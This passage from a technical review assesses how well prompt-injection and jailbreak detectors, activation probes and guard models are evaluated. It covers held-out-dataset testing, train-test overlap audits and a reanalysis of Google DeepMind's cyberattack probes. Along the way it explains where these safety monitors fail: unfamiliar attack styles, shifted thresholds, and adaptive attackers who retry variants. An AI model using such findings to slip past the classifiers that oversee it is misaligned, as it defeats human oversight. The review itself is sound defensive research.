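A feature counts as a shortcut if leaving out one of the datasets cuts its weight by at least half. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 on Gemma. The count depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it rises from 7 to 28 as the share of its weight that a feature must keep to avoid counting as a shortcut rises from 30% to 70%.

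A feature can have low retention without being an artefact. Mosscap, which supplies nearly all of the benchmark's password-extraction attempts, accounts for six of the 14 Llama shortcuts. A feature that recognised password requests would lose weight when Mosscap was held out, even if it described the attack perfectly.

Removing all 14 features lowered AUC by only 0.1 point, from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin concludes that other features made up for the loss and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. But removing the features was a weak test of whether the shortcuts cause the gap. The main text calls the figure a pooled AUC, but the appendix describes it as the average of separate AUCs for the mixed datasets. A feature that merely marks a dataset has about the same value for all of its items, so removing it can hardly change how those items rank against each other.

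Fomin tried seven ways to make the detectors generalise better, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma.

| Attempted fix | Change in LODO result, points |
|---|---|
| Train the detector so that its internal features do not reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Weight samples inversely to the size of their dataset | −1.0 |
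| Weight samples inversely to the square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless samples | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

These changes are all small, but they appear to be in accuracy, so they are not directly comparable with the 8.4-point gap in AUC. The tuning was not exhaustive, and other settings might work better. The most informative result came from removing the 16 directions, which raised accuracy on the LLMail email injections by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed the overall result by only 0.02 points on average. The directions that identify datasets therefore also seem to carry information about attacks.

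A follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), appended a short instruction to each prompt telling the language model to classify the input, and read the probe at the end of that instruction. In LODO tests on nine datasets with malicious prompts, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". The paper presents the method as a way to rank prompts better and does not claim to eliminate the gap.

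In an earlier, independent study, *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence that probes learn superficial patterns. They trained each probe on one malicious and one harmless dataset. Accuracy on held-back items from the same two datasets was above 98%. Simple classifiers that count words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95% on such tests, so the datasets were easy to tell apart by wording alone. On new datasets, one Llama-3.1-8B probe correctly passed 86% of harmless Dolly prompts but caught only 29% of HarmBench prompts. These drops are much larger than those Fomin reported, probably because a probe trained on one dataset per label cannot separate harm from dataset style.

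Wang, Wei and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A Llama probe trained on a harmless dataset and AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, still flagged 79% of the AdvBench prompts that GPT-4o had made harmless. When GPT-4o also reworded those prompts, the probe flagged only 4%. The probe therefore relied largely on phrasing, which Fomin could not have shown by removing 14 features.

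### What would widen or narrow the measured gap

**Choice of layer.** Fomin chose each model's layer and token position using LODO accuracy. This favours the LODO result, so an independent choice would probably widen the gap. The effect should be small for Llama-3.1-8B, where Fomin used the final layer even though another scored half a point higher, but it could be larger for the other models. Across seven combinations of layer and position on Llama, LODO accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3%, and a developer who relied on cross-validation might have picked one of the worse combinations.

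**Pooled AUC.** LODO trains a separate classifier for each held-out dataset, and Fomin calculated one AUC from all their scores. This AUC therefore compares one classifier's score for a malicious Mosscap prompt with another's score for a harmless Enron email, although the two classifiers may use different scales. Holding out a malicious dataset also leaves fewer malicious examples for training, which tends to lower the scores of the held-out malicious examples. For a similar reason, classifiers trained on random data in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) had AUCs consistently below the expected 0.5. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) also reports that pooling causes a strong downward bias and that averaging the AUCs of separate folds removes it.

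The folds of ordinary cross-validation resemble one another, so pooling mainly lowers the LODO result, and correcting for it would narrow the gap between the two. Fomin reduced the problem by giving the two classes equal weight in training, but this does not put all the classifiers on one scale. For the sparse autoencoder features, the average AUC within mixed datasets was 0.867, compared with a pooled AUC of 0.838. This suggests that pooling has an effect of a few points, although the two figures cover different datasets and use slightly different settings. Pooling cannot explain the whole gap, because AUC within a single held-out dataset was as low as 0.655, on BIPIA.

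An AUC cannot be computed within the 11 datasets that have only one label, so David and Fomin compared the malicious prompts of each dataset with one shared pool of harmless prompts. By this measure, Qwen was close to the ceiling, with an AUC of about 0.95 without the added instruction. In the earlier study, however, the Qwen models had the largest gaps. The two studies used different Qwen models, dataset collections and metrics, so this reversal has several possible causes, but it makes ranking models by the size of their gap unreliable.

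The official test splits and the LODO data contain different items, and three of the six test splits are much smaller than the LODO data for the same dataset. These differences make each gap less certain but do not bias it in a known direction. Deepset's test split has only 116 items, so the difference between its two accuracies has a standard error of about four points, and its 2.5-point gap could be due to chance. Sampling error is far too small to explain the gaps of 16 to 25 points.

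**Different definitions of "malicious".** Deepset includes prompts meant to produce politically biased answers, while other datasets contain attempts to steal data through an agent's tools. With a random split, a classifier can learn the definition used in each dataset. Under LODO, it has to apply the other datasets' definitions to the one left out. If those definitions contradict 10% of the held-out labels, even a detector that applies them perfectly will be 90% accurate. Labelling every dataset by one definition would narrow the gap between random-split and LODO accuracy. An operator whose policy differs from that definition would still see errors of this kind until someone relabelled the data to match the policy.

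**Related datasets and missing attack types.** LODO can be too easy when a similar dataset remains in the training data. Holding out AdvBench and HarmBench together, instead of one at a time, reduced accuracy on them from 71.1% to 44.6%. About a tenth of the samples, all harmless, had exact duplicates in other datasets, which slightly inflates LODO scores. But leaving out Mosscap, together with the small Gandalf dataset that Fomin merged into it, removes both collections of password-extraction attempts, so the classifier is tested on a new kind of attack as well as a new source. A developer who has some examples of each attack type should expect a smaller drop in accuracy.

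These effects work in opposite directions, and the benchmark is too small to estimate the gap precisely. Fomin gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the LODO AUC, which treats the 105,000 samples as independent. If the 17 datasets are instead treated as a sample of the sources a detector might be used on, the average LODO accuracy of 80.6% has a standard error of about four points. There is still good evidence that the gap is substantial, because large drops appear in separate datasets and in another team's experiments.

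### Dropping a benchmark without retraining

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026, Illinois Institute of Technology) tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models on about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, half harmful and half harmless. Its "leave-one-benchmark-out" test drops one benchmark and recalculates the averages from the others. The models stay unchanged, so the test shows how much a comparison depends on any one benchmark, not how well a classifier handles a new source.

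Dropping any one of the seven benchmarks left the F1 ranking of five general-purpose models unchanged, with a rank correlation of 1.0. This is limited evidence of stability, because each recalculated average shares six benchmarks with the original and the models' F1 scores are widely spread, from 0.44 to 0.82. Rankings differ much more between single benchmarks. When the five models are ranked by the average of their two error rates, the rank correlation between BeaverTails, a set of labelled questions and answers, and XSTest, which tests for exaggerated refusals, is about −0.1. OLMo-2-7B comes last on BeaverTails, where it misses 94% of harmful items, but second on XSTest.

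For the guards, Hu checked only whether their average FPR and calibration error stayed below those of the general-purpose models. Both did in all six tests, which left out the Ethics benchmark because judging immoral actions is outside the guards' purpose. The difference in FPR was large to begin with:

| System | FPR | Share of harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% |
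| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |

The guards' average FPR is about 10%, less than a third of the other models' average, so dropping one benchmark was unlikely to reverse the comparison. The check does not show that the ranking of the four guards is stable. WildGuard and Aegis also trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names, and averaging over the remaining benchmarks does not make those sources new to them.

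Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ranked 15 released prompt-injection detectors by recall at an FPR of 1% on BIPIA and on two benchmarks of AI agents' tool outputs, AgentDojo and τ-bench. The rankings agreed little between benchmarks. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.01 and 0.31 for the three pairs. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA material, caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA and 2.1% on AgentDojo. Rankings by FPR at the detectors' default thresholds agreed more between the two agent benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.67. A team choosing a detector should therefore look at results on each benchmark separately, especially the benchmarks closest to its own use.

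### Real traffic and attackers who adapt

A held-out published dataset may differ greatly from the prompts an operator receives. Dolly, for example, consists of ordinary questions and instructions. Under LODO, Fomin's probe flagged 0.4% of Dolly but 17.4% of the Enron emails. LODO does not measure how much of each kind of material a product receives. Fomin notes that LODO can be too optimistic or too pessimistic if the chosen datasets are unrepresentative.

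Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested for this problem on ToxicChat, a dataset of prompts from real chatbot users. They set the thresholds of five detectors on 200 Dolly prompts, aiming for an FPR of 5%, and ran each detector with four language models. On ToxicChat, the FPR exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations. For a linear probe like Fomin's, it was between 12.4% and 19.8%. With only 200 prompts, some deviation is normal, but most of the increases were too large to be due to chance. The probe had also been trained on other Dolly prompts, which probably lowered its scores on that dataset.

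Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought the FPR back to about 5% but reduced recall. The linear probe's average recall over 12 families of jailbreaks fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2, and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna, another chat model. An evaluation that used Dolly as its only harmless data would have shown neither the false alarms nor the recall lost in correcting them. LODO can reveal part of this problem if its harmless datasets are varied and the threshold stays fixed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that the Gate AI evaluation uses LODO to test how well thresholds transfer. The operator still needs a sample of its own traffic to set the threshold.

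Testing on a held-out dataset does not measure how well a detector handles attackers who adapt, because the attacks in the dataset do not change in response to the detector. Suppose a detector catches 80% of attacks from a new source, and an attacker can send ten variants whose chances of detection are independent. The probability that at least one variant gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Variants of one attack usually have correlated scores, which would lower this figure, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than random attempts. Liu therefore treats recall on fixed benchmark attacks as an upper bound. Fomin recommends separate adversarial testing and cites experiments by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks bypassed 12 published defences.

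## Audits of overlap between training and test data

Holding out a dataset keeps its items out of training only if the training datasets contain no copies of them. Public AI safety datasets contain many prompts taken from one another, so a test prompt can enter the training data through another dataset. An overlap audit searches the training data for exact and near copies of test items.

### Ways to search for copies

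The simplest method is exact matching after normalisation. The auditor converts all text to lower case, collapses repeated spaces and looks for identical strings.

Other audits look for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) uses runs of 13 words, following the audit of GPT-3, while *K2-Horizon* (2026) uses runs of eight tokens. A long run rarely occurs in two texts by chance, so a single match is usually enough to flag an item.

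Shingles are short overlapping fragments of a text, such as every run of three words. Unrelated texts often have a few shingles in common, so the auditor flags a test item only if a high proportion of its shingles also occur in a training text.

Embeddings let an auditor compare texts by meaning instead of wording. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The auditor then finds the closest training text for each test item, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

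Suppose the training data contain the question "How do I keep my tomato plants alive while I am away for two weeks in August?" The test set might contain the same question in capitals, the same question with "pepper" in place of "tomato", or a paraphrase such as "I'm going on holiday for two weeks in August, how can I stop my tomato plants from drying out?"

| Method, after normalisation | Capitals | One word changed | Paraphrase |
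|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Shared run of 13 words | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Shared run of 8 words | Found | Found | Missed |
| Shared three-word shingles | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Embedding similarity | Highest | High | Probably high |

A shingle cutoff of 50% would catch the changed word but not the paraphrase. A 20% cutoff would catch the paraphrase but also flag "Will you be in Rome for two weeks in August?", which shares three of its eight shingles with the training question. Embeddings handle this case better but would probably also flag a different question about watering roses. Someone then has to decide which matches are copies.

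Because each method misses some overlap, some developers combine them. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search for exact matches, then for 8-gram overlap, then for similar embeddings.

False matches are common in safety data. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) audits a guard model for text and images and finds that some test answers share 13-token runs with the training data only because language models refuse requests in the same stock phrases.

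### Two audits that found test items in the training data

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a small guard for Russian and English trained on 464,092 examples. While assembling the data, they compared new examples with four of their test sets using three-word shingles. They had abandoned an earlier rule based on runs of four characters because it removed 92–96% of the candidate examples.

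After training, the developers scanned the finished training data again and found overlap with 21.3% of the 1,964 test prompts in Aegis-2.0, an NVIDIA safety dataset, including 176 substantial verbatim matches. Aegis-2.0 was one of the four sets they had tried to keep out of the training data. The removal rule varied between stages of data assembly. The stage that supplied most of the data removed only exact copies of whole messages and flagged near copies without removing them. A stricter rule had removed too many harmless Russian examples on the same topics as harmful ones.

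The scan also found overlap with 27.1% of a Russian prompt-injection set, 10.0% of the attacks in the S-Eval benchmark and 3.2% of ToxicChat. Oblakov and colleagues tested the scan by planting test items in the training data. It found them even when a fifth of the text was cut off. But the scan compares words within one language, so it can miss translated items. It found only 0.07% overlap with the English prompt-injection set, although that set contains the same attacks as the Russian one.

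Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, used exact matching to check their Polish classifier's training data for test items. The data contained 899 of the 900 test items in PL-Guard, a hand-labelled Polish benchmark, and 765 of the 900 in its adversarial version, because the team had added both test splits as ordinary training sources. They therefore excluded PL-Guard from their results. They also removed 149 of 1,000 items from KLEJ CBD, a cyberbullying benchmark, and 461 of 24,000 from BAN-PL, a set of social-media posts.

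Three other benchmarks had no exact matches with the training data, but Górski and colleagues point out that this does not make them independent of it. The same caution applies to the 851 items left in KLEJ CBD after exact matches were removed. KLEJ CBD comes from a collection that also supplied training data, so near copies could remain.

### Two audits that found little overlap

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that checks the actions of AI agents before they run. They used embeddings to compare the training data with five benchmarks. In every benchmark, at least 99.7% of test items had a similarity below 0.90 to their closest training instruction.

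The significance of this result depends on the similarity cutoff. In the TS-Bench-Harm benchmark, a quarter of the test instructions had a similarity of 0.80 or more to a training instruction. A paraphrase could score that high, but so could two unrelated requests to send an email. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues measured the similarity between each training instruction and its nearest neighbour in the training data, which averaged 0.78 in one part of the data and 0.83 in the other. The averages between test and training instructions were lower, at 0.64 to 0.74, which suggests that the test instructions are not unusually close to the training data.

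Descriptions of the agents' tools overlapped more. In R-Judge, another of the benchmarks, up to 29% of test items with tool descriptions had a training neighbour with a similarity of 0.90 or more. Many tools do similar jobs, so this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone copied the descriptions.

In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured n-gram overlap between the training data of Tri-Guard, which checks agents' plans, and the tasks and tool descriptions in two benchmarks, ASB and AgentHarm. They tested seven values of *n* from 1 to 13. Overlap was substantial for single words and short phrases but fell to zero at ten words. They conclude that Tri-Guard's results reflect generalisation rather than memorisation.

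The audit is good evidence against verbatim copying but weak evidence against other kinds of overlap. GPT-5.4 rewrote many of the training tasks, and rewriting breaks up long runs of matching words, as the paraphrase of the tomato question did. There is still some reason to expect little overlap, because the training tasks came from different benchmarks than the two used for testing. An embedding search like that of Zheng and colleagues would have been a stronger check.

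### How much overlap raises a score

Overlap shows how many items a detector could have memorised, but not how much its score has risen. If a share *o* of the harmful test items overlaps with the training data, then

reported recall = *o* × recall on overlapping items + (1 − *o*) × recall on the rest

The reported recall therefore exceeds recall on the non-overlapping items by *o*, the share of items that overlap, times the difference between the two recalls. With 21.3% overlap and 80% recall on the non-overlapping items, overlap would add at most 4.3 points. It adds nothing if the detector does no better on the items it has seen. When nearly every item overlaps, as with PL-Guard, too few items remain for a comparison.

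Oblakov and colleagues made this comparison by scoring their guard again without the overlapping items.

| Test set | Items removed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-2.0 prompts | 199 exact matches | F1 0.8229 | F1 0.8230 |
| Aegis-2.0 prompts | Items with at least 50% overlap (394 in all) | F1 0.8229 | F1 0.809 |
| S-Eval attacks | The whole overlapping attack family | Recall 0.806 | Recall 0.784 |
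| Russian prompt injections | Overlapping items, by several rules | Recall 0.999 | Change below 0.001 |

The exact copies do not seem to have raised the guard's F1 on Aegis-2.0. If it had classified all 199 correctly and about half were harmful, removing them would have lowered F1 to about 0.80. The larger removal lowered F1 by 1.4 points, but part of that drop may come from a change in the share of harmful prompts, which affects F1.

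The S-Eval comparison is harder to interpret because the overlapping items might be easy even for a guard that had never seen them. They all belong to one family of jailbreaks whose standard wording appears in the training data. The guard caught 99.6% of that family, and removing the family lowered recall by 2.2 points. Scoring a guard that had not seen these jailbreaks on the same two groups of items would separate the effect of memorisation from that of difficulty.

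For the Russian prompt injections, removing items reveals little because the guard missed only four of 4,417 attacks. Oblakov and colleagues therefore say that the 0.999 should not count as an independent estimate. The English translation does not show whether the guard memorised the attacks either. The guard caught 88% of the attacks in English, 12 points fewer than in Russian, but the smallest Qwen3Guard model had a 16-point gap in the same comparison, catching 73% in English and 89% in Russian.

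Górski and colleagues did not compare scores with and without the overlap. On KLEJ CBD, they report only an F1 of 0.671 on the remaining 851 items, so the effect of the 149 removed items is unknown. On the memorised PL-Guard test, they report an F1 of 0.997 for detecting unsafe text, with 1.0% of safe text flagged. On PolyGuardPrompts-PL, which had no exact matches, they report an F1 of 0.562, with 35.7% of safe text flagged. Much of that difference could come from the benchmarks, because PolyGuardPrompts-PL is a machine translation with labels from a different harm policy.

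Zheng and colleagues removed 186 of their 3,000 training examples because the tools in them closely resembled a benchmark's tools. They then trained a second guard with identical settings and tested it on the same items as the first. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 79.2% to 80.9%, and average F1 from 80.9 to 81.1.

This design avoids the problem of easy items, because both guards are scored on the same test. Accuracy rose on some benchmarks and fell on others, by up to 3.2 points, as might happen between any two training runs. The experiment makes a large benefit from similar tools unlikely but could not detect a small one. It also covers only the first stage of training, and the published guard went through a second.

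Sun and colleagues report no such comparison for Tri-Guard. With no long matches, they had no overlapping items to remove.

### A test on newly written prompts

An evaluator who cannot see a guard's training data can write new prompts and check whether the guard performs worse on them than on public ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Young reports this comparison for nine of the guards and suggests contamination as a possible cause of the drop.

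But about 38% of the prompts in the public set are harmless, compared with 7% in the new one. A guard that flags very little gets most harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls on the new set even if its recall stays the same. The last two columns of the table remove this effect by showing the share of harmful prompts that each guard caught, as implied by Young's totals. The ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

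| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
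| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–48% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |

(WildGuard's published figures disagree by about five prompts, so its ranges are wider.)

LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy but caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so nearly all of its drop comes from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B's recall fell by more than 50 points, and four other guards also had large drops. Memorisation and two other differences between the sets could each have contributed to these drops.

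Of the 800 harmful public prompts, 700 come from two collections of jailbreaks, many of which use role-play. A guard can learn to recognise that style without having seen the test prompts. Most of the new prompts present a request as business, research or customer service, so recognising jailbreaks helps little with them.

Some of the new prompts are also barely harmful. In one, a customer asks for a refund after the return period because a grandmother has died. In another, a supposed researcher asks how an organisation would detect a disinformation campaign. Young counts both as attacks that a guard should refuse, but a guard trained to flag weapons, hate and self-harm could reasonably allow both. Young reports high agreement among the annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.89), but they may have agreed on a policy that the guards were never trained to apply.

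Young wrote the new prompts to test specific ways of evading guards, and acknowledges that they may be biased towards attacks expected to succeed. The guards' combined error rate was 96.8% on the business-framed prompts, compared with 9–28% on JailbreakBench, a public set of direct requests. Harder prompts could produce such a difference even if no guard had trained on JailbreakBench.

Young acknowledges that the experiment cannot prove contamination. To isolate memorisation, an evaluator would need new prompts that match the public ones in topic, style, difficulty and labelling policy. Including a guard known not to have trained on the public prompts would also help. If that guard did equally well on both sets and another guard did much worse on the new set, memorisation would be the most likely explanation for the second guard's drop.

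In the HiveTraceGuard-Pro study, Oblakov and colleagues kept 156 Russian dialogues aside until the guard was final. The guard flagged 56.3% of the 71 safe replies in these dialogues, compared with 4.3% of the safe replies in the main Russian development set. Memorised test items can hardly explain this gap, because the development set had only three exact matches with the training data, all two-word greetings. The held-out safe replies continue role-play from jailbreak attempts without containing anything harmful, so the more likely cause is an unfamiliar kind of text.

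### Overlap through pretraining

All four audits searched only the data used to train the guard itself. Most guards start from a language model trained on large amounts of web text, which may include public safety benchmarks. A guard could therefore have been trained on a test prompt even if its developers never used that prompt.

Overlap between test data and pretraining data probably has a weaker effect than overlap with the guard's own training data. The pretraining data may include a prompt without its safety label, or include it only once among billions of documents. But some web pages contain benchmark prompts together with their labels, and none of the four audits measured how much this matters.

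Outsiders can check pretraining data only when the developer releases them. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) uses Olmo 3, a language model with open training data, to search for items that match benchmark questions in meaning. It compares embeddings of items from four reasoning and programming benchmarks with embeddings of all the later training data and a 1% random sample of the pretraining data. The search found some paraphrased duplicates, but none for one of the benchmarks. A 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing a document that occurs only once, so it can help estimate how common duplicates are but cannot show that a particular test item has none.

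For most other models, outsiders depend on what the developer reports. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a tool that samples n-grams from each document at regular intervals and examines the surrounding text when one matches a benchmark. The *K2-Horizon* team scanned all its training data against 208 benchmarks and removed the matches for the 18 it reports results on. It found contamination to be rare but warns that its method misses paraphrased or translated items. A safety benchmark outside those 18 could also remain in the data.

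*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* reports scores with and without overlapping test items, but for general benchmarks, not safety ones. It tests whether a method of selecting pretraining data improves a model's benchmark results. Removing 163 overlapping test items changed the method's advantage over random selection from 2.05 to 2.10 percentage points, so the overlap had not produced the advantage.

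Comparisons between guards are also weakened because outsiders often cannot inspect even a rival's safety training data. Górski and colleagues removed test items that their own classifier had seen, but could only presume that the other guards had not trained on the remaining items. One of those guards, HerBERT-PL-Guard, had an F1 of 0.816 on PolyGuardPrompts-PL, compared with 0.562 for their classifier. It may be better at that task because its training used a similar set of harm categories, but without its training data, they could not rule out that it had also seen some of the test prompts.

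## Developers' studies of classifiers meant for production

A company that plans to run a classifier on its users needs to know the real error rates, because false alarms will block customers and missed attacks will reach its model. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published studies of classifiers they built for this purpose, with enough detail to recalculate several of the results.

### The data in Google DeepMind's probe study

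Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google runs on Gemini. The table shows how they divided their data. Some test-set sizes are not listed, or differ from the size implied by the published error rates. In those cases, the implied size is given in brackets. For example, nearly all the miss rates for very long attack prompts are multiples of 1/231, which implies a test set of 231 prompts.

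| Data | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 1,206 | 8,283 | 33,132 |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0 | 202 | 812 |
| Harmless security questions | Not listed | Not listed | (149) |
| Harmless security conversations | Not listed | Not listed | (61) |
| Short attack prompts | 1,928 | 483 | 918 (431) |
| Attacks over several turns | 41 | 80 | 320 (259) |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 0 | 429 | 1,718 (231) |
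| Known jailbreaks | 0 | 4,277 | 17,108 |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model | 0 | 103 | 431 |

An overlap check probably explains the smaller number of very long attacks. The team built 2,147 of these prompts around short attack requests, then removed the 1,711 that contained requests from the training data, which left 436. Without this check, about 80% of the very long attacks would have contained a request that the probes had trained on.

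The team deliberately excluded programming requests from the ordinary short prompts in the development set and used only programming requests for those in the test set. A threshold chosen on general conversation in the development set therefore has to work on code, much as it would have to keep working if a product's traffic changed after launch. The real traffic in the training set also came from a different Google product than the traffic in the other two sets.

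Programming requests resemble requests for cyberattacks more than most conversation does, so the published false positive rate (FPR) is probably higher than the rate across all of a product's traffic. The change in data also puts the probes at a disadvantage against the study's prompted Gemini judges, which have no threshold that could be wrong for the new data.

The test data contain far fewer independent requests than prompts, because some sets reuse requests from others. The 17,108 jailbreak prompts and the rewritten attacks are all versions of the short attack prompts in the test set, and the very long ordinary prompts contain programming requests from the ordinary test set.

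An attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 87.9% of attacks in very long prompts. After training on long prompts as well, it missed 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. The design that the team selected for further study missed 3.0% without training on long prompts. It computes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so a long harmless text cannot dilute the score of a short attack.

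### How the study weights errors

Kramár and colleagues summarise each classifier's results in a single test error, a form of detection cost. They weight false alarms on ordinary prompts at 50, misses at 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions at 2. They reason that attacks are very rare, so the classifier must almost never flag ordinary prompts, but that it may occasionally flag a harmless question that looks like an attack.

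False alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as misses, which corresponds to a β of 10 in the cost formula. This weighting would be appropriate if about 1% of prompts were attacks and a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, or if about 0.1% were attacks and a miss were 100 times as bad. Security questions have such a low weight that flagging another 10% of them counts no more than flagging another 0.4% of ordinary prompts. Security professionals who use the product might weight these errors differently.

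The published results do not follow from the formula as printed, which gives every dataset its own weight. There are two sets of ordinary prompts, two of harmless security questions and five of attacks, so the weights add up to 129. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best classifier in the study, the formula gives

(50 × (0.25 + 0.74) + 2 × (14.09 + 19.67) + 5 × (8.58 + 6.06 + 13.51 + 8.74 + 20.65)) / 129 ≈ 3.14%

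The published test error is 2.04%. That figure results from first averaging the error rates within each of the three groups and then applying the weights to the averages:

(50 × 0.495 + 2 × 16.88 + 5 × 11.51) / 57 ≈ 2.04%

The second calculation reproduces the published test error of all 16 classifiers, to within rounding. It also reproduces all 15 results in an appendix where the weight for misses is 1 instead of 5. The team therefore seems to have used the stated weights but printed a misleading formula. In effect, each of the five attack sets has a weight of 2, not 5. Anyone who applies the printed formula to another detector will get a number that can't be compared with the published ones.

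The next table shows how much the weighting affects the results. For the last column, the team retuned the probes' thresholds for the lower weight.

| Classifier | Published test error | Printed formula | Published, with a weight of 1 for misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 3.14% | 1.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 4.16% | 0.94% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 3.93% | Not given |
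| Rolling probe, maximum over tokens | 2.50% | 3.55% | 0.95% |
| Best probe from an automated search | 2.53% | 4.20% | 0.96% |
| Rolling probe selected by the team | 2.64% | 4.24% | 0.88% |
| Flagging nothing | 8.77% | 19.38% | 1.89% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from second to fourth place if the formula is applied as printed. Lowering the weight for misses to 1 moves Flash from first to eighth. Flash flags more harmless prompts than Pro, and its verdicts cannot be adjusted for the new weights. The selected probe has a threshold that could be adjusted. With the lower weight, its false positive rate on ordinary short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.21%, while its miss rate on rewritten attacks rose from 42% to 70%.

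Developers can change a language-model judge's balance of errors only by changing its prompt. Kramár and colleagues tried nine prompts and found that the changes mostly reduced one kind of error but increased the other. No prompt beat the original on both, so they kept the original.

The last row of the table follows from the study's weights, but the study doesn't report it. A detector that flags nothing misses every attack and raises no false alarms, so its test error is 5/57, or 8.77%. The selected probe's test error is 2.64%, about 30% of that. One of the linear probes has a test error of 8.63%, almost the same as having no detector. Two of the 16 classifiers are far worse than no detector, at 21.93% and 38.14%, mainly because they flag many very long ordinary prompts.

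Kramár and colleagues first used a weight of 1 and changed it once, because it led to very high miss rates. If they saw those miss rates on the test set, the test results influenced the choice of metric. But the change made their selected probe compare less favorably with the three Gemini judges. Its test error was lower than that of all three with the original weight, but higher than that of two of them with the new weight.

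They also write that the rolling probe with the maximum over tokens outperforms all the language models, but their results do not show this. The probe's published test error of 2.50% is higher than Flash's and Pro's. Under the printed formula, the probe beats Pro but not Flash. With the lower weight, it beats Flash but is 0.01 points behind Pro.

Small samples make the order of the top classifiers uncertain. The 812 very long ordinary prompts together have as much weight in the test error as the 33,132 short ones, so each long prompt counts as much as about 41 short ones. One more false alarm among the long prompts raises the test error by 0.054 points, and the difference between Flash and Pro equals about three such false alarms. Even with the verdicts and weights fixed, Flash's test error has a standard error of about 0.2 points because the test data are limited.

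### One hundred seeds for each design

The team trained each design 100 times. For each design, the study reports the test error of three runs: the one the team kept because it did best on the development set, a middling one, and the one that did best on the test set. Comparing the first and third shows how much the published results would have improved if the team had chosen runs by their test set performance.

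| Probe | Middle run | Run chosen on development data | Best run on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten designs | 4.9% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Selected rolling probe | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

Choosing on the development data lowered the test error by an average of 0.8 points (median 0.3), though it slightly raised the error for one design. Choosing on the test data would have lowered the published error by a further 1.4 points on average, but the reduction varied widely between designs. It would have been only 0.1 points for the simplest linear probe and 3.9 points for another linear probe.

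This selection bias is large enough to reverse the study's comparison with language models. Four of the ten designs had a run with a test error of about 2.0% or less, which matches or beats Flash's 2.04%, so a team that reported its best test runs could have claimed that several probes were at least as good as every language model.

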